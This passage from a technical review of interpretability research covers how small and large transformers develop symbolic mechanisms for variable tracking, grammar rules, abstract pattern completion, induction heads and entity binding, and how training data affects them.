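To locate the mechanism, the researchers patched in activations from a second run in which the relevant chain started with a different digit, such as 9 instead of 7. If patching one position at one layer changed the answer to 9, that position carried the value at that layer.

When the answer was not near the top of the program, the value moved along the chain. In the example, it would go from the 7 to the b in "c = b", then to the c in "e = c", then to the e in the last line, and finally to the colon, where the network produces its answer. A head in layer 6 was mainly responsible for the first move, with some help from one in layer 7. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handled the next two moves, with the layer 8 head taking part in both. Three heads in layer 11 then brought the value to the colon.

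For this to work, the model must be able to look up the value of b at any position where it is needed. At the 7 in "b = 7", the residual stream holds the digit and the variable's name in separate groups of directions. The name works like an address in computer memory, and the digit is the content stored there. When Wu and colleagues swapped only the digit directions between two programs, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases, and when they swapped only the name directions, it did so in 87%. This is much more direct evidence of indirection than a swappable rule vector.

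The evidence is less complete for four-step programs, which have the longest chains. Patching traced the value only as far as the second position in the chain, even though the network answered these programs correctly too. The value may take several routes at once, so that changing just one would not change the answer.

The researchers also used classifiers to try to read the values of all the variables from the activations at the end of each line, but these identified at most 31% of the assigned values. The researchers suggest that the network tracks only the assignments that matter for the query. However, information in this transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the network processes "c = b" before it reaches the last line, which contains the query. It must therefore work out values on distractor lines as well. A better explanation for the low score may be that each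 line stores its own value and no single position stores the whole list.

### The shortcut remains in the finished network

The first-line shortcut persisted alongside the general mechanism. When the answer was on the first line, patching the colon in an early layer changed the answer in over 80% of cases throughout training. The digit went from the first line to the end without passing along the chain. For other programs, the general mechanism overrode the shortcut. The second-line shortcut was active only early in training.

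Accuracy on the usual test programs doesn't reveal this, because both methods give the right answer there. The difference appeared when Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines and chains of up to 13 steps. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was below the second line. When the answer was on the first line, which was the case the network had learned first, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines and declined as the chains got longer.

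The network kept its superficial solution after learning the general one, whereas in the usual account of grokking a network switches from the first to the second. A network can therefore have a symbolic mechanism and still not use it for every input.

### Two grammar rules that fit the same questions

All six of these runs reached the same kind of solution, but networks trained from different random seeds can learn different rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied this with a task in which the network turns a statement into a question.

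For example, the statement "The cat will chase the mice that can't climb" becomes the question "Will the cat chase the mice that can't climb?" Two rules give this result. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "will", "can't" or "does") to the front. The *hierarchical rule* moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules give different results for "The cat that can't climb will sleep". The hierarchical rule produces "Will the cat that can't climb sleep?", while the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Can't the cat that climb will sleep?"

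Every training question fits both rules, and the out-of-distribution test contains only sentences for which the two rules give different answers. A network scores 100% on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule. Both rules are abstract in that they work for any nouns and verbs, but the linear rule is still a shortcut because it depends on a regularity in the word order of the training questions. Qin and colleagues measured only the networks' behaviour, so their results don't show whether a network that follows the hierarchical rule represents the sentence's structure internally.

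Since the questions don't favour either rule, any preference has to come from something else. The training data also include statements that the network copies. Some have a *center-embedded* clause, which interrupts the main clause, as "that can't climb" does in the sentence about the sleeping cat. Others are *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end.

The researchers trained six-layer transformers on each version of the data with the same 50 random seeds. When the data had no center-embedded statements, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the networks strongly preferred that rule. In both cases, the networks scored 100% on new questions of the same kind as those in training. The sentences that the networks only had to copy therefore determined which rule they used to form questions.

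### Mixed data and unstable runs

Qin and colleagues then created five datasets, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy, and varied the proportions of center-embedded and right-branching statements. Networks trained mostly on one kind usually adopted the corresponding rule, but replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made networks considerably less likely to adopt the hierarchical rule.

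With 10% right-branching statements, some of the networks that settled on a rule scored close to 100% on the test and others close to 0%. Their average score would therefore not represent any of them.

Many networks never settled. Their test accuracy swung up and down during training while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed at its ceiling. To measure these swings, the researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated its *total variation*, the average change in accuracy from one test to the next:

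*TV* = (1/*T*) · Σ |*Acc_t* − *Acc_{t−1}*|,

where *T* is the number of tests and *Acc_t* is the accuracy on test *t*. A network that always scores 100% has a total variation of 0, and so does one that always scores 0%. If the score alternates between 20% and 80%, the total variation is 0.6. In every data mix, the networks with stable scores ended at either 0% or 100%, so stability went together with following one rule consistently.

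A second task, changing sentences from the past to the present tense, produced a similar pattern. The network should make the verb agree with its subject, but a shortcut is to make it agree with the nearest noun, which gives "the keys to the cabinet is". As the share of center-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%, with the total number of examples fixed, most networks came to make the verb agree with its subject. Intermediate mixes again led to unstable runs.

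These results suggest that generalization may come late because parts of the training data compete. When Qin and colleagues trained networks on the original question data, which contains both kinds of statement, all of them followed the linear rule at the point their training error levelled off. Some began using the hierarchical rule only later, often with large swings. The researchers argue that this competition caused the delay, since networks trained on only one part of the data showed no such gradual change. Such competition can't directly explain why the flip rate rose so late in Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies, because their data had no comparable division into two kinds of example.

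### Low, intermediate and high diversity

The proportion of center-embedded sentences affects which rule a network adopts. Qin and colleagues tested whether diversity has a different effect by varying the number of sentence structures among the copied statements. "The cat sees a mouse" and "A dog hears the bird" count as one structure because they differ only in their words. Each dataset still had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, and all the statements were center-embedded.

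| Sentence structures | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | Networks memorize how to treat familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Behaviour differs between seeds and over time |
| 50 or more | Stable | Networks follow the hierarchical rule |

In these experiments, a network that memorizes can still handle some sentences it has not seen. A network trained on a single structure applied the hierarchical rule to questions with the same or a similar structure, but its accuracy on very different structures was about 25%, which Qin and colleagues treat as random guessing. When the training data contained five structures, accuracy no longer depended on how similar the test sentence was to the training sentences.

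The number of examples was constant, so the change can't come from a larger dataset. But a dataset with more structures is also more likely to include the test structures or similar ones. Familiarity might therefore explain part of the improvement, although the result for five structures suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

The pattern also appeared in data that favoured the linear rule. In this experiment, 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, and the researchers varied only the structures of the other 1%, which were center-embedded. As variety increased, the networks again went from memorization through instability to a stable rule, this time the linear one. Center-embedded sentences usually encourage the hierarchical rule, but here making them more varied led the networks to follow the linear rule more consistently.

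Without that 1%, the networks learned neither rule and scored about 25% on the test. Right-branching statements vary little in structure, which may be why they did not produce even the linear rule on their own. In these experiments, diversity made a network more likely to learn some general rule, but the dominant sentence type in the data determined which rule it learned.

The random seed mattered most at intermediate levels of diversity. With very few or very many structures, nearly all seeds gave the same kind of result, so a few runs would have been enough to find it. Between 5 and 20 structures, a researcher with three runs could easily have concluded either that the networks learn the rule or that they don't. Many of the experiments described earlier used one to five runs per setting. Their results far from a threshold are probably reliable, but where exactly the threshold lies is much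 less certain.

### Different rules from the same data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) kept the data the same and varied the networks, training 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is valid. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to come after a matching opening one. "(())" satisfies both rules and "()))" neither. The out-of-distribution test used strings like "))((", which satisfy only the counting rule.

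All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, to varying degrees. A third group classified a string as valid if it began with an opening parenthesis. This method gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid familiar strings, so these networks can't have used it on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that this method is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they found that some of the networks that ended up counting had earlier gone through a period when their test accuracy matched that of the first-parenthesis method. The first-line shortcut in the programs task also remained after the network stopped depending on it, but that shortcut still produced answers on familiar inputs.

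Weight decay pushed networks toward consistent rules, but which rule it favoured depended on their depth. The leftover method appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay. With weight decay, all the one-layer networks used the counting rule. Weight decay also made counting more common in three-layer networks, but it made nesting more common in two-layer networks.

The networks all trained on the same million strings, but in different orders. When two rules fit the data equally well, which one a network learns can depend on the random seed, the number of layers and the training settings. Adding more strings that satisfy both rules or neither would not distinguish the intended rule from the other.

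Li and colleagues could often predict a network's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings. Networks with attention heads that tracked whether a parenthesis had closed too early usually followed the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled some of these heads, they found that the heads had been working against that rule. An internal pattern can therefore predict a rule well without being part of the mechanism behind it.

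### Longer training without a rule

Longer training may not be enough for a network that has memorized its data to find the rule. In Li and Webb's experiments, the flip rate rose late in training even without weight decay, which helps networks move from memorization to a rule in many studies of grokking. But Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, combined long training with strong weight decay and found no sign of a rule.

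Ootani used transformers with about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters and worlds small enough to test every input. One world contains a single object with a colour, shape, position and size, which makes 128 possible objects. The network has to give the next value in a repeating cycle. If the colours run red, green, blue, yellow and back to red, the answer for a green object is blue. Ootani left 30% of these steps out of training, so a network might never see that red follows yellow.

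The networks memorized the training data after about 40 passes. Ootani continued training to 4,000 passes, using four strengths of weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0, but accuracy on the missing steps was exactly 0% in all 20 runs.

This is a clear case against expecting networks to learn rules from longer training alone. But as Ootani points out, a short list of known steps is easy to memorize, and the world may be too small for learning the rule to help much. The test is also unusually hard because red is the next colour only after yellow. If that step is missing from training, red is never the right answer to a training question about the next colour. Training then probably lowers the probability of red for all such questions, which would explain why the networks did worse than chance.

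A second experiment tested binding with two objects, one on the left and one on the right, each with a colour and a shape. The networks learned to answer questions about the left object's colour and shape and the right object's colour, but were never trained to give the right object's shape. They scored at or below chance (25%) on this last question in all five input formats Ootani tested. In the three formats tested with larger networks, networks up to 25 times as large still scored no higher than chance.

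The networks often gave the left object's shape instead of the right object's. In one format, they did so in 87% of cases where the two shapes differed. Yet a simple classifier could identify the right object's shape from the residual stream about 95% of the time. The information had reached the position where the network produces its answer, but the network did not use it. When Ootani changed the shapes in the input, the answer depended much more on the left shape than on the right one.

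Adding a small number of examples of the missing question to the training data improved accuracy, which using a larger network had not done. With 2% of those questions in the training data, accuracy on the rest was still near chance. With 20%, or about 51 of the 256 possible questions, it rose to between 82% and 96% in four of the five formats. In the fifth, which mixed the objects' properties in a way that was hard to decode, it reached only about 48%. The 51 examples may have let the networks learn the new question separately, so the result doesn't prove that they combined what they knew about "right" and "shape".

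### Whether a rule lasts

There is less evidence about how long symbolic solutions last. The mechanism that follows assignments was still in place when Wu and colleagues stopped training. In one setting that Minegishi and colleagues studied, however, networks learned to complete analogies and later lost the ability. The unstable grammar networks moved toward the hierarchical rule and away from it again, sometimes repeatedly, while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed the same.

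In the revised version of the study, Ootani withdrew a claim that some of the tiny networks could, for a short time early in training, answer the missing question about the right object's shape. In the first version, average accuracy in one format seemed to peak at about 36%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But this figure averaged each run's highest accuracy, which random fluctuations alone can push above chance. When Ootani compared all 20 runs at the same point in training, the highest average was 27%, too close to 25% to distinguish from guessing.

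## Evidence from language models trained on natural text

Most of the networks described so far learned from data that researchers built around a rule or a binding problem. Ordinary text isn't built that way, so those experiments can't show whether it also produces symbolic mechanisms. The best evidence that it does comes from Yang and colleagues, who did most of their detailed analysis on Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of 80 layers). Given two finished triples, the model completed a third with 95% accuracy.

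### Three stages on one prompt

The prompts put a caret between the items and each triple on its own line:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is "ks". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three stages:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, act at the third item of each finished triple. They mark the second "iac" as role A because it matches the first.
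2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, act at the last caret, where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third items of the finished triples and collect the role stored there. The model now predicts role A but has not yet chosen a token.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, also act at the last caret. They look for the item with role A in the unfinished triple, find "ks", and raise the probability of that token.

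The last step supplies the indirection that Yang and colleagues require of a symbolic mechanism.

The idea for the symbol abstraction heads came from the *abstractor*, a modified transformer designed so that some attention layers cannot pass on a token's identity. The values in those layers are learned vectors that don't depend on the input, so the output reflects only how the items relate to one another. Llama's design doesn't impose this restriction, so if its heads leave out most of the information about a token's identity, they must have learned to do so.

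### Patching, attention and disabled heads

Yang and colleagues looked for the symbol abstraction heads using the kind of patch described earlier, which changes an item's role but not its token. Patching at the last caret instead, with the same pair of prompts, can reveal symbolic induction heads. The companion experiment, which swaps "ks" and "ixe" but keeps the rule, identifies the retrieval heads.

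The patches took effect at different depths, in the order the proposal predicts. Changing the role worked in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the last caret, while changing the token worked in later layers at the last caret.

If each of the 5,120 heads had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 256 would seem to matter by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold, at which there was less than a 5% chance that even one irrelevant head would pass. A fairly small set of heads passed for each stage.

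The attention patterns of symbol abstraction heads also fit the proposal. These heads attended from the third item mainly to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. The pattern was sharper in the second triple than in the first, although each triple contains all the information needed to compare its own items. The model therefore seems to use the first triple to prepare for the second, and the simple description of the heads does not include this.

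To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues disabled them one after another, starting with those that had the largest patching effects. For all three types, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result. This control rules out the number of heads removed as the explanation for the drop, but the important heads may also serve many other tasks.

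### How independent of the tokens the roles are

Yang and colleagues measured this with representational similarity analysis. The table gives each component's correlation with the patterns expected for roles and for tokens, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Component | Role pattern | Token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction heads, outputs | 0.56 | 0.24 |
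| Symbolic induction heads, outputs | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads, queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval heads, outputs | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The models convert tokens to roles and then back to tokens. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads retain less token information than those of the symbol abstraction heads.

A component can hold some token information and still represent the role the same way for every token if it keeps the two in separate directions. When Yang and colleagues tested a classifier on new tokens, it identified the role correctly 98.6% of the time from symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% from symbolic induction heads. In an earlier version of the study, before adding this test, they wrote that the model more likely performs an approximate version of the three stages.

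They also suggest that imperfect abstraction might explain *content effects*, in which people or language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. Nobody has shown that the leftover token information causes such errors in Llama. However, the role pattern was weaker on prompts the model got wrong. The correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads, but only from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads. The errors may therefore arise more in predicting the next role than in assigning roles to the finished triples.

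Symbolic induction heads are also less like induction heads than their name suggests, because they find abstract roles largely by position. An induction head that worked on roles would look for an earlier point where the same role had just occurred, but these heads might instead look up the role at the same place in the earlier triples. ABA and ABB can't distinguish these methods, so Yang and colleagues used the longer rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys matched an item's place in its group (0.63 and 0.73) better than they matched the previous role (0.33 and 0.29). Finding roles by position works when every group has the same length, and prompts with groups of different lengths would show how much the mechanism depends on that.

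Heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads were largely the same as the heads that produce *function vectors*, with a correlation of 0.86. A function vector is an activation that encodes the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as "give the capital of this country". The high-scoring heads were mostly not the model's ordinary induction heads, since scores for symbolic and ordinary induction had a correlation of only 0.11.

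### Other models and other tasks

The 13 models came from four families. The nine from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families were all nearly perfect on the puzzle when given ten finished triples, and each had all three types of head. The smallest of the nine has 2 billion parameters.

The exception was GPT-2, which Yang and colleagues tested in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that these models had low accuracy and rarely developed symbol abstraction heads. Using patching, they found very few such heads under ABA and none under ABB, although they found heads that passed the tests for the two later stages. GPT-2 may therefore identify the rule in some other way when it gets a puzzle right.

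Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two kinds of analogy. The first task gave the model a change such as [i j k] to [i j l], where the last letter moves one step forward in the alphabet, to apply to new letters. Its accuracy was 99.2% on this rule and 82.0% on a rule that moves the first letter one step back. The second task gave it pairs of synonyms or antonyms to continue. It ranked the right word above the word from the opposite relation in 77.0% of synonym cases and 88.4% of antonym cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

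In patching experiments, the same three stages appeared in the same order for both kinds of analogy, but often in different heads. The heads that retrieved letters under the two alphabet rules were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.94). For synonyms and antonyms, the scores of the symbolic induction heads had a correlation of −0.63, so heads important for one relation tended not to be important for the other. The model seems to go through similar stages on each task without using one general-purpose symbol processor.

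Retrieval also isn't enough when the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. In the alphabet task, the MLP layers had their largest effects after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves a letter from the prompt and then computes the next one. Synonym and antonym tasks differ even more from the puzzle, because the relation depends on what the words mean.

### Why the circuit doesn't reveal its cause

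These results show that symbolic mechanisms can arise in models trained on natural text, but not that the diversity of the text produced them. Yang and colleagues studied already trained models whose developers have not published their full training data. Nobody trained a version of Llama on a less varied corpus for comparison. Natural text also varies in vocabulary, relations, positions and roles at once, so even a link between diverse text and these mechanisms would not show which kind of variety mattered.

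GPT-2 is the closest comparison, but it differs from the newer models in size, design and training data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms may emerge only above a certain scale of model or data. But small size alone does not prevent a network from learning symbol abstraction. Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads, though not the later stages, in networks with the dimensions of GPT-2 small trained only on the puzzle. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Harma, 2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template from synthetic sequences. GPT-2 may have seen too little text or the wrong kind, or modelling the rest of English may have taken up its limited capacity.

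The transformer's design probably helps as well. Yang and colleagues point out that queries, keys and values give every transformer a way to compare items and a form of indirection before training.

A direct test would train the same model on several corpora and count the symbol abstraction heads at regular intervals during training. A brief search found no study that tracks these heads across pretraining checkpoints or mixtures of text, though one may exist. The closest experiments concern simpler copying heads and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

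### Data that favour learning from the prompt

This line of research began in 2022, when Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label images after seeing a few labelled examples. A network can solve such a task by using the examples in its input (*in-context learning*) or by storing each label in its weights. As Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) recount in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, three properties favoured in-context learning and discouraged storage: similar items came in bursts, items within a class varied, and class membership changed. A Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are common and most are rare, was the only property that produced high levels of both. Later work has narrowed these conclusions. Aoyama and colleagues find that the shape of the distribution affects induction heads only when the data contain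 barely enough repetition. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, find that in-context learning covers abilities that can develop separately, so a result about copying labels may not apply to other uses of a prompt.

### When repeated text produces induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model with 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They repeated the experiment with many settings and with models of up to 350 million parameters, and also analyzed public models of up to 7 billion. To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence twice and measured how much attention went from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first.

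The heads formed at a predictable point. If *B* is the number of sequences the model processes before each change to its weights and *C* is the length of a sequence, the number of updates needed was approximately

*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62).

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, the heads should form after about 2,800 updates if *B* is 16 and about 780 if *B* is 512. The larger batches still use more text, about 407 million tokens compared with 46 million. Model size had no significant effect. The formula includes nothing about the content of the text, yet the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. But it is based only on training runs that used natural language, so it can't predict what would happen with very different data.

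Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of text chunks in which some pair of neighbouring tokens occurs more than once. A larger share produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they appeared. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair.

A second experiment used artificial sequences based on the token pairs of natural text, and the researchers could set two properties of these sequences separately. Suppose "lighthouse keeper" occurs early in a sequence. *Frequency* measures how often a token such as "lighthouse" appears again later. *Reliability* measures how often "keeper" follows those later appearances of "lighthouse".

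Reliability mattered more. If tokens came up again at 10% of positions and the old continuation followed 90% of the time, induction heads formed. If tokens came up again at 90% of positions and the old continuation followed 10% of the time, they did not. Both datasets have the same number of repeated pairs (9% of positions), but copying is usually right in one and usually wrong in the other. Across 60 models, the boundary between success and failure was roughly

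reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378.

At a frequency of 90%, the reliability has to be about 16% for heads to form. At a frequency of 10%, the formula gives a reliability of about 37%, although heads already formed at 30%.

The last experiment used fully synthetic sequences, so the researchers could vary the distribution of tokens and whether tokens fell into categories, somewhat like parts of speech. When repetition was very common and reliable, neither factor affected whether induction heads formed, as long as each token affected the next. When repetition had a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only in data that had both a Zipfian distribution and categories.

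The repetition that helps in these experiments occurs within a single text, so it need not conflict with the evidence for diversity. If "keeper" followed "lighthouse" in every text, a model could store the pair in its weights, and copying it from the context would add little. Copying is most useful when a pair recurs within one text but differs from text to text. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding about changing class membership, though Aoyama and colleagues did not vary how much the repeated pairs differed between texts.

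The results also can't be carried over directly to symbol abstraction heads, because induction heads copy tokens without representing roles.

### Training without the signal for copying

The two mechanisms might still be connected during training. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads appear abruptly, at about the time models become much better at using their context, and proposed that these heads underlie a wide range of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt later found signs that some induction heads turn into the heads that produce function vectors. If function-vector heads had to start as induction heads, training on data without repetition would prevent more abstract abilities from developing.

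Şahin and colleagues tested this with a training method called Hapax. The model trains on ordinary text, but its prediction of a token doesn't count toward the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared together in the context. For example, the second time "lighthouse keeper" appears, the model gets no training signal for predicting "keeper".

They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. They trained one in the usual way and the other with Hapax, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the training error. Excluding tokens this way is close to manipulating the data, although both models received identical text.

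Hapax greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. The researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random for a third model, which reached 93.5%. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens they excluded, not from the smaller amount of training signal. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads showed strong induction-like attention at some point, compared with one in the Hapax model.

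The researchers then tested both models on 34 *abstractive* tasks, in which the model must produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". In some tasks, many questions share the same answer, so the right answer may appear among the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore also tested the models with examples chosen to exclude the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

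| Tasks | Ordinary, usual examples | Hapax, usual examples | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Abstractive learning still occurred when copying was lost, and when the examples did not contain the answer, it appeared at about the same point in training in both models. Excluding the answer from the examples reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on sentence-level tasks from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent skill on those tasks came from reusing answers in the prompt.

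The Hapax model's lead in the last two columns may be partly an artefact. In the example about capitals, every answer follows a colon. If "Paris" followed a colon again, the pair would be a repeat and would not count in training. Because only tokens that follow a colon for the first time count, the model can learn to avoid earlier answers. This helps when the experimenters have excluded the right answer from the examples but hurts otherwise. The evidence that Hapax preserves abstractive learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that Hapax improves it.

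Şahin and colleagues also re-examined a measure that earlier researchers had used to identify when in-context learning begins, the difference between a model's error at the 50th token and at the 500th. In ordinary training, this measure improves suddenly. When they calculated it without the tokens that a model could predict by copying, the jump disappeared even for the ordinary model. The jump therefore marks the start of copying and gives little information about when more abstract uses of context begin.

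The main comparison used one training run per method. Two more runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. However, all the models were weak on many of the tasks, and larger models might depend on induction heads in ways these do not.

The most relevant finding for symbolic mechanisms is that heads producing function vectors still developed under Hapax, and the model still needed them for abstractive tasks. In Llama, heads of this kind were largely the same as the symbolic induction heads, so the Hapax result indirectly suggests that the middle stage of the circuit doesn't depend on strong induction heads forming first. The connection is loose because Yang and colleagues measured the overlap in a much larger model, using ABA and ABB prompts.

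Şahin and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so other researchers could look for the three stages in both models. They would have to choose the prompt format carefully, because the Hapax model could fail on ABB even if it represented the rule correctly. With carets between the items, the ABB answer in "ks ^ ixe ^ ixe" repeats the pair "^ ixe", which Hapax training discourages, while the ABA answer in "ks ^ ixe ^ ks" repeats no pair. It is also uncertain whether either model can solve the puzzle well enough for such a test, given that GPT-2 did badly at 1.5 billion parameters.

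## Binding by position or by content, and the effect of adding images

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) identified binding IDs, the tags that link an entity to its attribute, in models trained on natural text. In one of their contexts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, so the correct answer to "Where does Bob live?" is Bangkok.

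In their account, each pair's binding ID consists of two vectors, which the model adds at the name and at the country. To test this, they estimated how the second country's binding vector differs from the first's by averaging over 500 contexts. They then added the difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should swap the binding vectors but leave the countries unchanged. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy measured against the original context fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' binding vectors instead had the same effect. Swapping both the names' and the countries' vectors restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

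The tags also worked across tasks. In contexts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from a task about favourite foods and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. It was 88% with the model's own tags, and guessing would give 33%.

Another experiment gradually swapped the position information attached to the two names. The answers hardly changed, so the model does not find a name's country by token position. But the model had already computed the tags before the swap, so the result doesn't show how it assigned them. Feng and Steinhardt identify the tag of the *k*-th pair with the number *k*, so the tag records the pair's place in the order.

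Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found this order in the activations of Llama 2 and several other models. Their contexts list seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. Along one direction in the middle layers, the activations for boxes with the same place in the list lay close together. When the researchers moved the activation for "Z" one step along this direction, Llama 2 answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. Some steps repeated or skipped an item, because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction.

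Models can also bind information without binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found that, in a multiple-choice task, an instruction-tuned model stored each option together with its letter, without a tag to connect them.

### Three ways to retrieve an item

Much of the early evidence for retrieval by order came from contexts with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms. The *positional mechanism* finds a group by its position in the list, the *lexical mechanism* finds it by the entity named in the question, and the *reflexive mechanism* follows a pointer directly to the answer token.

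Normally all three give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers ran a model on two prompts:

```
Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?
```

They copied the residual stream at the second prompt's last token into the first prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. Without the patch, the model answers "tea" to the first prompt.

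| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second person in the list | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes after it, and a search for "tea" won't find it there. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that produces a pointer to "Tim".

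The patch might also have carried the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the first. When they patched the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod". This is the expected result if the patch held a pointer to a token missing from the first prompt. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

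In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last of 20 groups but explained only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. For those middle groups, the model often chose a group near the right one, as if its record of the group's position were only approximate. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

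They also wrote a formula that predicts a model's answer probabilities from a weighted mixture of the three. Its predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the real probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional formula that put all the probability on a single group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. That score understates how useful position is, because position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84 when the probability could spread to neighbouring groups.

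Adding up to 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and nearly eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long context.

### Adding images to a text task

These studies examined finished models and did not vary their training data. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small 12-layer transformer to see what would change its method of binding. A typical problem might list a red circle and a green triangle, state that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and ask which item goes with red. The transformer has to link red to the circle, then the circle to item A. The actual problems used tokens for 216 colours and 216 shapes.

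The training had several stages:

1. *Text:* The problems became harder in steps, ending with up to eight objects in shuffled order.
2. *Noise:* The researchers put 100 tokens that the network could not attend to between neighbouring colour-shape pairs, which moved the pairs further apart.
3. *A simpler text task:* The network named the shape that went with a colour, or the reverse.
4. *Images:* Pictures of coloured shapes replaced the list of colours and shapes, while the rest of the problem stayed in text. A pretrained image encoder, whose weights did not change, turned the pictures into vectors. This stage used only 8 colours and 13 shapes.
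5. *Return to text:* The network trained on 20% image problems and 80% text problems, then on text alone with the full vocabulary.

Some networks then received noise training again. All the networks were nearly perfect on text problems with up to eight objects, and the table gives their average accuracy on those with more than eight.

| Training | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 |
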